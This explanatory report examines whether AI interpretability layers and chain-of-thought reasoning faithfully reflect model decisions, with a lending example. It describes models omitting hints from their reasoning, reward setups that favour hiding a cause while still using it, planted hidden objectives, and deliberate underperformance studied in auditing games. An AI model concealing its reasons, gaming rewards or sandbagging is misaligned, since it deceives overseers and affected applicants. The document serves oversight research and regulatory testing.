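2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Pick out the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it acknowledges the hint.

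The result is

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

A tester could do the same to the lender's model by adding the line "A senior colleague would refuse this applicant." If the model switches from "approve" to "refuse" but its written reasoning mentions only income, that reasoning has probably left out a cause of the decision.

According to Young, Chen and colleagues found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Young found higher rates. The models Young tested switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those cases (69.7%). Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size had little effect. The newest of these models date from early 2026, and developers have since released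 much stronger ones.

The higher rates don't show that models have become more forthcoming. Young also retested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgement, and a possible update to the model by the company.

The choice of judge matters a great deal. Young mainly used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for phrases such as "the professor said", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

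| What the hint told the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data give this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Sonnet often judged that the reasoning didn't rely on the professor's opinion. A model can note the opinion, claim to solve the problem independently, and arrive at the professor's answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models by the second method and seventh by the first. If a law required a minimum acknowledgement rate and let developers choose the judge, many could pass without changing their models.

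A law would also have to specify whether it means the reasoning text or the final answer. In a rougher count of keywords, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers that users read. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A loan officer who saw only the final answer would miss most of what the reasoning disclosed.

Two earlier results that Young cites are more worrying for the lender. Chen and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If postcode improves the lender's predictions, it is more like a helpful hint, so tests with harmful hints could greatly overstate how often the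 lender's model would disclose using it. The puzzle result comes from a single model, though, and may not carry over to loan applications.

### What the experiment cannot show

Some answers change by chance. Suppose a model picks C in 20% of runs without the hint and 35% with it. The hint accounts for only 15 of every 35 C answers, and the other 20 would probably have occurred anyway. A model that acknowledged the hint exactly when it mattered would score 15 ÷ 35, or 43%, and look evasive. Young ran each question once per condition with the randomness turned down, which reduces chance changes, but adding any sentence to the prompt can still change the answer when the model is nearly split between options. To account for this, *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) runs each question 500 times with and without each hint on Qwen and Gemma models, and 200 times on a third model, SmolLM3.

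A high acknowledgement rate can also be worthless. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations on equal numbers of cases in which a hint did and didn't affect the answer. In the part where a user stated an opinion, Anthropic's Opus model had to explain another model's verdicts, and it blamed the user's opinion every time. Opus would get a perfect acknowledgement rate, but it did no better than guessing at telling the two kinds of case apart. A better score is

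share of real influences reported × share of non-influences left unreported

which gives Opus 1 × 0 = 0. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released OpenAI's code for a measure of this form, g-mean², along with most of the company's test datasets.

A missing acknowledgement doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is false, either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, cited in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), argues in its subtitle that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A professor's opinion might lead a model to look at option C again and find a real argument for it. If the model relies on that argument and writes it down, the text is incomplete but still describes much of what happened. In the refused borrower's case, though, the omitted part might be what made the refusal illegal.

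Finally, the experiment covers only causes that someone thought to plant. A model could acknowledge every professor and never mention a postcode, and a model that recognizes the test may behave differently in it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for problems without planting anything, for example by checking whether models gave the same answer to opposite questions. If the lender's model answers "yes" to both "Is Ana a greater risk than Ben?" and "Is Ben a greater risk than Ana?", and writes a sensible paragraph each time, at least one paragraph is a rationalization. The study found such failures on ordinary questions. Models trained to reason at length did better but still weren't entirely faithful.

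### What happens when someone grades the text

A developer who dislikes a model's written reasoning could reward the model for writing reasoning the developer prefers. Suppose the lender's model makes the right decision 90% of the time when it uses postcodes and 88% of the time when it doesn't. The lender adds 0.10 to the reward whenever the reasoning doesn't mention a postcode.

| What the model does | Decisions | Bonus | Total reward |
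|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the postcode and mentions it | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Stops using the postcode | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Uses the postcode without mentioning it | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Hiding the postcode gets the most reward, and a bigger bonus wouldn't change that. Training might still produce the second option, because hiding a cause while using it takes some skill, but the reward pushes towards the third.

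OpenAI tries not to grade its models' reasoning. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains in *An Alien Mind* that rewarding only results does not directly reward models for hiding bad intentions in their reasoning. Pachocki adds that this rule is getting harder to keep because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages.

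Grading can also happen by accident. OpenAI found that it had graded reasoning text while training several released models, despite its policy against doing so. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly accepted OpenAI's evidence that this did little harm, and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

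A law that scores explanations would make the regulator a grader. Even if the lender didn't use the score in training, it would still select for good-looking text, though more weakly, if it trained ten versions of the model and released the one with the best score. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that a language model rate whether people can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. This is an easy way for developers to notice that the text is deteriorating. It would be risky as a legal threshold, because a fluent and complete but false derivation would pass.

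Requiring companies to show the text to customers creates similar pressure. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, mainly to protect it from such pressure and partly to stop others from training models on it. If every applicant could read the raw reasoning, the lender would want to train out the confusing, rude or legally awkward passages. A statute could require the lender to store the raw text for inspectors and send applicants a separate explanation. That would protect the text, but applicants would again get only an account written afterwards.

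Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose training written reasoning without a judge. They reward reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, as measured by mutual information, which researchers also use to measure leakage. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them because of training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. The training also made the reasoning of models without this problem more relevant to their final answers.

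This is promising, but an informative text can still give the wrong reason. Suppose the lender's model writes "income too low" before every refusal and "income sufficient" before every approval, but decides by postcode. The text predicts the decision perfectly, so I(text; decision) is at its maximum. Bakker and Anwar's method might rarely produce text this misleading, but a regulator would need a separate test to find out.

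### Relying on the text while it remains informative

Written reasoning can be useful for oversight even if it isn't always faithful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, accepts that monitoring this reasoning will miss some misbehaviour, as every other known method does, but recommends investing in it alongside other methods. In a post about the paper, its authors describe such monitoring as a medium-term measure that might not work for superintelligence but would give researchers more time to study capable models while their reasoning is still readable.

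Young cites a similar argument by Baker and colleagues that text can be useful for monitoring without exactly matching the computation. For the lender's inspector, a paragraph that gives the postcode as a reason is good evidence of a problem, but a paragraph that doesn't mention it is much weaker evidence that there is no problem. A law could reasonably allow the text as grounds for starting an investigation, but it shouldn't let a lender use the text to end one.

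So far, most efforts to preserve readable reasoning rely on companies measuring and reporting it. In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and colleagues announced that OpenAI would report how well each new frontier model can control its reasoning text, and they repeated the company's commitment not to train that text directly. In the EU, a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as a possible safety measure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Companies that sign the code must send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as turning monitorability reports into an official filing.

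Others want governments to go further. Pachocki calls for widely mandated safety bars that developers must meet before they continue, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that developers shouldn't gain capabilities by giving up people's ability to scrutinize AI. But in the 2025 talk, Korbak warned that most policies to protect readable reasoning involve complicated trade-offs. The only policy Korbak saw as having no significant downside was measuring monitorability and using the results in training and release decisions.

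How much a government has to do depends on the size of the monitorability tax, Delaney and colleagues' term for what a developer gives up to keep its models monitorable. If the tax is small, published measurements and a voluntary agreement might be enough. If it is large, each developer has a reason to abandon readable reasoning before its competitors do, even if all of them would prefer to keep it.

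Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments start building ways to verify compliance now, whatever the tax turns out to be. A rule against grading the reasoning would be especially hard to verify, because the violation happens during training and may leave no visible trace in the text. OpenAI had a policy against grading and full access to its own training runs, but it found the accidental grading only after building an automated system to search for it.

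## Warning signs that a layer has become ceremonial

OpenAI could search its own training runs for accidental grading, but most people who deal with an interpretability layer have no such access. Outsiders and ordinary employees can still notice warning signs before anyone runs a deep technical test. Evidence from other fields supports two of these signs, results that bunch just above a legal threshold and near-identical explanations. The other five are inferences from how decoupling works. Nobody has yet checked any of the seven on interpretability layers known to be ceremonial or sound.

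### Results just above the threshold

Suppose the law requires named concepts to account for at least 90% of a model's predictions, and several hundred lenders publish their figures. Without the rule, a histogram of those figures would probably show a smooth hump with no jump at 90%. If lenders adjust the model or the measurement until they pass, the histogram will dip just below 90% and spike just above it.

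Economists measure such a spike by fitting a smooth curve to the results well away from the threshold and extending it through the range near it. They use the extended curve to estimate how many results would have fallen in that range without the rule. The numbers below are invented.

| Reported coverage | Lenders predicted by the curve | Lenders observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% to just under 90% | 30 | 8 | −22 |
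| 90% to just under 92% | 30 | 52 | +22 |

About 22 (73%) of the 30 lenders that would have fallen just short ended up just above the line. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews this method, which economists first developed to study taxes and now use in other fields. The method needs many results, so a single lender's result of 90.3% reveals very little.

New York's high school exit exams, the Regents Examinations, show how a spike can come from false results. Teachers used to mark papers from their own school. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimate in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that from 2004 to 2010 teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would have been just below a pass mark in the core subjects. The guidelines made this easier by requiring schools to re-mark maths and science papers that scored 60 to 64, just below the pass mark of 65. The state ended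 this re-marking in 2011, and inflation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the marking.

This is strong evidence that the spike came from the marking rather than from what the students knew. Pressure on schools and teachers to raise pass rates didn't seem to explain it. Dee and colleagues think many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing, so even deliberate inflation can have a kind motive. Auditors' false pollution readings in Gujarat also clustered just below the legal limit.

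English hospitals had a similar spike, but some of it reflected real changes in care. From 2004, emergency departments had to deal with nearly all patients within four hours. Visits were 2.5 times more likely to end in the last ten minutes before the limit than in any other ten-minute window, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* (2018), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Staff could have produced this spike by falsifying times or rushing patients out, but *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that the policy cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes and their mortality by 14%. Doctors also admitted more patients to hospital.

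Bunching therefore shows that people responded to a threshold, but not how they responded. A lender at 90.3% may have manipulated the measurement, or it may have improved its layer until it passed and then stopped. The regulator could also cause some bunching by letting lenders that narrowly fail try again, since some will pass by luck if the measurement is noisy. And if lenders with low scores don't publish them, as may have happened with New York's missing hiring audits, there will be a dip below 90% but no spike above it.

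### Near-identical explanations

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict a post or an account. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls this the most developed existing example of a rule on what the record of each decision must contain. Platforms also send the statements to a public database, where researchers can compare them.

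*Automated Transparency* (2024) examined the field in which platforms must describe the facts behind each decision. Google Shopping used the same template in 99.5% of its statements. In 98.5% of TikTok's statements, the field contained little more than a note that TikTok had investigated on its own initiative. Facebook and Instagram used only two entries, one for content and one for accounts, and both reported only a violation of the terms of use. AliExpress gave details, such as a seller selecting the wrong brand name, so the form allowed them.

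A template satisfies a duty to give reasons with almost no effort, and the same template can be used whatever drove the decision. If the lender's letter-writing module doesn't use what the network computed, its letters will probably vary less than the decisions they explain.

One common way to compare two texts is cosine similarity. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the number of times word *i* appears in each text, then

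similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. "Income too low for this loan" and "debts too high for this loan" have six words each and share four, so their similarity is 4 ÷ (√6 × √6) = 0.67. That score is high for texts that give different reasons, because each word in "for this loan" counts as much as the words that state the reason.

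Another method looks for stock phrases. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, studied the annual reports of more than 15,000 companies outside the US. They looked for four-word phrases that were extremely common in a company's home country, and left out phrases that regulations probably required. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, applied a similar measure to US annual reports:

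boilerplate share = words in sentences containing a four-word phrase that at least 75% of firms use ÷ all words

The share was 29% for the median report between 1996 and 2013. Sentences that repeated an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report made up 67% of the median report.

Dyer and colleagues found that high-risk companies were already discussing their risks before a 2005 rule required it. Low-risk companies added a lot of text after the rule, and it had more stock phrases and fewer specifics than the high-risk companies' text. One would expect this from firms that comply but have little use for the disclosure, although a low-risk company may also have little to disclose. Mandates don't always increase boilerplate. Lang and Stice-Lawrence found that it fell when countries required companies to adopt international accounting standards.

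Repeated text can also be informative. *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes more than 23,000 filings by US mutual funds. About 80% of the language on strategy and risk came from the previous year's filing. Lawyers and compliance staff had already agreed on it, and any change meant another round of review. But the funds that changed their wording most also changed their holdings most, so unchanged text was a fairly good sign that a fund's strategy hadn't changed.

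Sometimes the regulator's own form is partly to blame. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) examines the 17 categories that platforms choose from when they report to the EU database. One is a catch-all for other violations of the platform's terms. A ban on dangerous products is also part of a platform's terms, so a report about a dangerous product fits both the specific category and the catch-all, and the form has no rule for choosing between them.

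For the lender, an inspector should compare the letters with the applications. Two people with the same problem ought to get the same letter, but the inspector has more reason to be suspicious if people with very different incomes and debts all get that letter too.

### Five signs inferred from how decoupling works

The evidence for the signs in this table is indirect at best.

| Sign | What to measure | Why a ceremonial layer might show it | Innocent cause |
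|---|---|---|---|
| A score reaches its maximum by definition | Whether a layer of random numbers would get the same score | The developer gets a perfect result without a working layer | Engineers use the score to catch software bugs |
| The layer costs nothing | Accuracy, spending and response time with and without it | A layer that predictions bypass can't make them worse | An interpretable model does the job equally well |
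| Explanations have no consequences | Decisions changed, repairs made and errors found because of them | Nobody relies on the explanations, or they don't describe the errors | The model makes few mistakes, or staff have no power to overrule it |
| The legal department owns the layer and engineers don't use it | Who opens it, who receives its alerts and who can delay a release | The company needs the layer only for the regulator | Lawyers send the letters, and engineers have better tools |
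| Nobody re-tests the layer after an update | The dates of the last test and the last update | The company already has its certificate | The update changed only the look of the screen |

The exact sum in Guide Labs' concept layer proves that a perfect score can be meaningless, but it doesn't prove that ceremonial layers get perfect scores more often than sound ones do.

A layer that doesn't reduce accuracy is more suspicious on some tasks than on others. The insurance model that had to decide from eight expert concepts lost about eight points of accuracy, so it would be surprising if an equally strict layer lost none on that task. On spreadsheet data, Cynthia Rudin's simple models seem to lose no accuracy. An expensive layer isn't reassuring either, since the lender could spend the money on the design of the screen.

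A lack of consequences becomes more telling as the number of explanations grows. Suppose a sound layer would lead staff to a recorded error in one of every 200 explanations, independently each time. The chance of finding none in *n* explanations is then

(1 − 0.005)ⁿ

If each explanation has a 0.5% chance of containing an error, the chance of no errors is 61% for 100 explanations but only 0.7% for 1,000. A lender that has shown its officers 1,000 explanations and recorded no errors should be able to explain why, though the reason may be that the officers had nowhere to record them.

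The mutual fund example suggests that legal ownership of the text is only a weak warning sign. The funds' lawyers and compliance staff controlled the text, and it still changed when the investments did. At the lender, it would be more useful to check whether anyone in the legal department is told when engineers change the model.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) argues that AI systems change so often that a manual assessment is likely to be out of date as soon as it is finished. An inspector working from old information may then pass a system that no longer complies. The paper offers no data for this, but the argument fits the lender well. If the lender retrains every month and tests its layer once a year, eleven of every twelve versions go into use untested, and drift could have begun in any of them.

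### How much a sign should change someone's mind

Suppose 20 of every 100 layers are ceremonial, and some sign appears in 60% of ceremonial layers and 15% of sound ones. It will then appear in 12 of the 20 ceremonial layers and 12 of the 80 sound ones. The probability that a layer with the sign is ceremonial is

(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.12 ÷ 0.24 = 50%

The sign raises the probability that a layer is ceremonial from 20% to 50%, but a regulator that fined every lender with the sign would still be wrong half the time. If ceremonial layers were rarer, say 5% of all layers, the same sign would raise the probability to only 17%.

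A second sign with the same rates would raise the probability that a layer is ceremonial from 50% to 80%, but only if the two signs appeared independently within each group. Often they won't be independent. A layer that engineers never open is also more likely to miss its re-test, so seeing both signs may add little to seeing one. A layer without the sign can still be ceremonial. Of the 76 layers without it, 8 are ceremonial, or about 11%.

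These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To estimate them, researchers would have to test a random sample of layers and record which signs each one showed.

### What happens when firms know the signs

Any such rates would also change once companies learned what the regulator was looking for. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder called this reactivity, meaning that people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. Their 2007 study, *Rankings and Reactivity*, used interviews with deans, faculty and staff to show how the annual *U.S. News & World Report* rankings changed the American law schools they were supposed to measure.

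The ranking formula included the entrance test scores of full-time students, so schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high scores. Some put applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes, whose students didn't count at the time. The formula also included graduates' employment, and some schools gave their own graduates temporary jobs. Other schools' opinions counted too, so schools spent money on glossy brochures to send one another. Rankings also influenced where students applied, which could turn a small difference due to chance into a real one the following year.

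Some of these changes may have helped students, as the four-hour target helped patients. But a part-time programme that exists to keep low scores out of a formula doesn't make a law school better, and the warning signs for interpretability layers would be just as easy to remove. The lender could have a language model reword every letter, aim for 93% coverage instead of 90%, and record a few trivial corrections each month. It could also move the layer to the engineering department on paper and re-run an easy test after every update. The bars would be no more accurate as a result. If these steps cut the sign's frequency in ceremonial layers from 60% to 15%, the same as in sound ones, seeing the sign would leave the probability that a layer is ceremonial at 20%.

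Fining companies for showing a sign would give them more reason to hide it, and would punish many whose layers are sound. A sign should instead trigger a test of the layer, with penalties only for what the test finds. In the example with 100 layers, testing the 24 that show the sign would expose 12 of the 20 ceremonial ones, if the test were perfect, for about a quarter of the cost of testing them all. The regulator would also have to test some of the other 76 at random, to find ceremonial layers that don't show the sign and to check whether the sign still works. The researchers who studied mutual funds similarly recommend using text comparisons to direct a limited number of examiners to the most anomalous filings.

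## How a layer can be tested against the computation

When a regulator selects a lender because of a warning sign or at random, it needs tests that compare the lender's interpretability layer with what the network computes. Of the tests in the table, the intervention test gives the most direct evidence of whether the lender's explanations are true. Without proof of identity, which doesn't itself test explanations, the other results may describe a model that the lender doesn't use with customers.

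| Test | What the tester needs | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | A control layer that is random or trained on shuffled labels | The layer's score reflects something it learned | Whether decisions depend on the layer |
| Intervention | The ability to change an application and rerun the whole network | The explanation predicts how the score responds to the changes tried | Changes that nobody tried |
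| Planted behaviour | Copies of the model with a hidden rule that the inspectors don't know | The layer helps people find rules of that kind | Whether rules that arise in normal training are as easy to find |
| Proof of identity | A commitment to one model before the test | The tested model is the one in use | Whether its explanations are true |

### Comparison with a random layer

A score for an interpretability layer means little until someone compares it with the same score for a layer that can't work. The idea goes back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier.

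The paper's simplest example is the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient, a common type of explanation, is (w₁, w₂), so replacing the weights with random ones changes the explanation. An explanation that stayed the same couldn't be describing what the model had learned. The researchers tried this on networks by randomizing all the weights, then one layer at a time. In a second test, they retrained the model on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the weights or the training data.

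However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the pictures used. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. A picture of a single object is a poor test because a map that highlights the object looks right for almost any model. The lender's regulator should likewise choose applicants whose income, debts and postcode don't all favour the same decision, because nearly any explanation would look right for someone who is weak on all three.

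*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for interpreting language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers train it on a finished model, so it isn't built in, but its output has the same form as a concept layer's sum.

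The first test used artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the simplest version, one type of autoencoder accounted for 67% of the variation in the data but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Another type recovered nearly all of them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types accounted for 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth 43%. The directions they recovered were mostly the common ones, so these autoencoders could miss an unusual reason for refusing a loan.

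The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models and compared them with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. One way to read the results is to ask how much of the possible improvement over the control the trained version achieved:

margin = (trained score − control score) ÷ (1 − control score)

| Measure | Trained | Near-random control | Margin |
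|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the internal state | 0.85 | 0.79 | 29% |
| Matching descriptions to text | 0.90 | 0.87 | 23% |
| Detecting a given concept | 0.72 | 0.69 | 10% |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | −4% |

The control was only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, but it could still reach about 0.6 with an unrelated direction that training favoured. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing to about 0.6, while detection barely fell. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on detection scores and weaker evidence against relying on reconstruction or editing scores. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of sparse autoencoders themselves.

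The editing result is still surprising, because people often take a successful edit as proof that a feature is real. The researchers replaced parts of the model's internal state for "Paris" with the corresponding parts for "Tokyo". A successful edit made the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people spoke French. A separate training step chose which parts to replace. With more than 70,000 directions available, such a search can find some that work even if they are nearly random. An edit is much better evidence if the tester has to choose the variable and predict the effect beforehand.

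### Predict the change, then make it

An intervention test compares a layer with the computation by checking whether the score changes by the amount the explanation predicts, to within a tolerance ξ. This is Guide Labs' agreement condition. The hint experiment is a rougher version of this test for written reasoning.

As with Steerling-8B, editing one term of a sum proves nothing, so the tester has to change the application and rerun the whole network. The new application has to resemble those in the training data. Guide Labs trains its model on text with words masked out, so inputs with missing words meet this condition. A lender's tester could use the salaries of real applicants with similar jobs.

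Suppose the screen implies that an extra £10,000 of salary would add 0.90 to the logit. The tester sets ξ at 0.10 and tries the change on 1,000 applications.

| Applicants | Number | Predicted change | Actual change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most areas | 900 | +0.90 | +0.88 | 0.02 |
| Areas with poor repayment records | 100 | +0.90 | +0.10 | 0.80 |

The average error is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.098, so the layer passes. But its explanations are badly wrong for everyone in the second group. If the lender approves anyone with a logit above zero, an applicant in that group with a logit of −0.5 is refused. The screen implies that the raise would bring the logit to +0.4 and get the loan approved. The raise would actually bring it to only −0.4, and the applicant would be refused again.

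A rule should therefore count the individual cases that fall outside the tolerance, separately for each group that matters, such as refused applicants, those near the cut-off and those in poorer areas. Small samples are not enough, because a random sample of 20 applications would have a 12% chance of including nobody near the cut-off. If 1% of a group's explanations were outside the tolerance, the chance of drawing 300 cases from that group without finding one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 passes in a row are fairly good evidence that the failure rate in that group is below 1% for that type of change.

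The tester should also change inputs that the screen leaves out. The lender's screen shows only income and debts, which implies that changing an applicant's postcode would have no effect. If the logit moves by 1.4, the screen has failed the test. A layer that accurately reported its residual would at least have shown that something else mattered.

Changing the postcode can reveal a second fault, leakage, in which a variable encodes something besides what its label says. Guide Labs points out that leakage can survive an intervention test. A variable labelled "sports" might also encode gender, and the explanation could still predict exactly what happens when someone turns that variable up. The tester can check the lender's layer for leakage by changing only the postcode. If the income bar moves, it is measuring something besides income.

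These tests find only influences that someone thought to change. Comparing real applicants can reveal others. The tester picks pairs of applicants with nearly identical bars and checks whether their scores are also nearly identical. A large difference shows that the bars leave out something important, even if the tester can't tell what it is. This comparison needs only the lender's records, but it won't catch a hidden factor that is the same for both applicants.

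Passing the test is also weak evidence that the next version of the model will pass. Guide Labs cites research in which two models with indistinguishable accuracy gave contradictory explanations for the same input. Each monthly version of the lender's network therefore needs at least a quick automatic test.

### Planting a rule and looking for it

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true reasons, so testers sometimes run an auditing game, in which they train a model to follow a hidden rule and ask people who don't know the rule to find it. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a language model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. In another study that year, by Taylor and colleagues, access to models' inputs and outputs wasn't enough to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

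Human teams can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, deference to mistaken users and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each copy learned its behaviour either from example conversations or from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods. Applying all four combinations to each behaviour gave 56 models.

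The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each target model and use one additional tool or set of tools. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, and didn't look inside the target.

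Tools for examining a model's internals helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training. A tool could also reveal the right evidence without leading to the right conclusion. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions and missed the behaviour.

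A test for an interpretability mandate should measure how much the layer adds to what inspectors can find without it. Suppose inspectors find the planted rule in 16 of 20 copies with the lender's layer and in 12 of 20 without it. Their success rate with the layer is 80%, but the layer has added only 20 percentage points. The inspectors should also examine copies with no planted rule, because some tools produce false leads. One tool in *AuditBench*, meant to make models more honest, produced false admissions of faults, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%.

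The interior tools in *AuditBench* were all applied to finished models, so the results don't show how well a built-in layer would work. Its models may also be unusually easy to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, while a behaviour that emerges in normal training could be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* adds that nobody knows whether tools that succeed with planted behaviours will also succeed with natural ones.

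California has long used a similar test on cars. Since the 2004 model year, the California Air Resources Board's *Malfunction and Diagnostic System Requirements* has covered the on-board diagnostics that turn on a warning light when emission controls fail. Carmakers must show that the system detects faults that testers implant. The rule also sets how severe a fault must be to trigger the light. According to Board slides published by the ICCT, the light must come on when a worn catalytic converter would let hydrocarbons or nitrogen oxides reach 1.75 times the standard. The rule includes tests of production vehicles, and under the enforcement regulation on Justia, a system that fails to comply on a production vehicle is nonconforming.

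An AI regulator could copy the threshold by requiring the layer to reveal any planted factor that moves the logit by at least 0.5, for example. But nobody has a list of the main ways a neural network can fail, as engineers do for emission systems. And while a worn catalyst installed for a test is much like one that wore out on the road, a rule planted by the lender's engineers may differ a great deal from one the network learned from ten years of repayment data.

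### Proof that the tested model is the one in use

A lender could pass every test with one model and use another for its customers. To prevent this, it can publish a hash of the model, a short string computed from the file of weights with a standard formula. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. If the lender also signs the hash digitally, it can't later deny that the hash is its own.

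Recording the weights alone isn't enough, because the lender could keep them and change how the software prepares the postcode or which bars appear on the screen. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that the record also cover the serving code, the rules that modify outputs while the model runs, and the time, with a tamper-evident log of changes.

A signed fingerprint also doesn't prove which model produced a particular score. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. Outsiders can try to identify the model from its answers, but *CertClaim* (2026) found that existing methods either accuse honest companies that have made permitted changes or miss models derived from the claimed one.

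Special hardware offers stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program and data it loaded. *Attestable Audits* (2025) used such environments to tie test results to hashes of the model, test data and test code. The prototype cost 21.7 times as much as running the model on an ordinary graphics processor. This method proves which model was tested, but the lender would need similar hardware in daily use to prove which model scores its customers. The method also requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer.

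Cryptographic proofs remove the need for that trust. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents one for almost exactly the lender's situation, where the bank wants to keep its model secret and the applicant wants to know that the explanation comes from the model that made the decision.

1. The bank commits to its weights by publishing a string that fixes them without revealing them. It also commits to a secret random number.
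2. The applicant submits an application and another random number.
3. The two numbers together determine several hundred slightly altered versions of the application, so the bank can't choose the versions that make it look good.
4. The bank's network scores all of them. An established method called LIME then finds the simple weighted sum that best fits those scores, and its largest weights become the explanation.
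5. The bank sends the decision, the explanation and a proof that it followed these steps with the committed weights. The applicant's computer checks the proof without seeing the weights.

With standard LIME, making a proof took at most about a minute and a half, checking it took 0.12 seconds, and the proof was at most 13 kilobytes. A lender could accept these figures, but the test networks had only two layers of 16 units, with fewer than a thousand weights in total.

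The proof also shows only that the bank ran LIME correctly. LIME can still describe the network poorly, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations. Each of those explanations would still have a valid proof. Intervention tests might catch this, which is a good reason to use them alongside the proofs.
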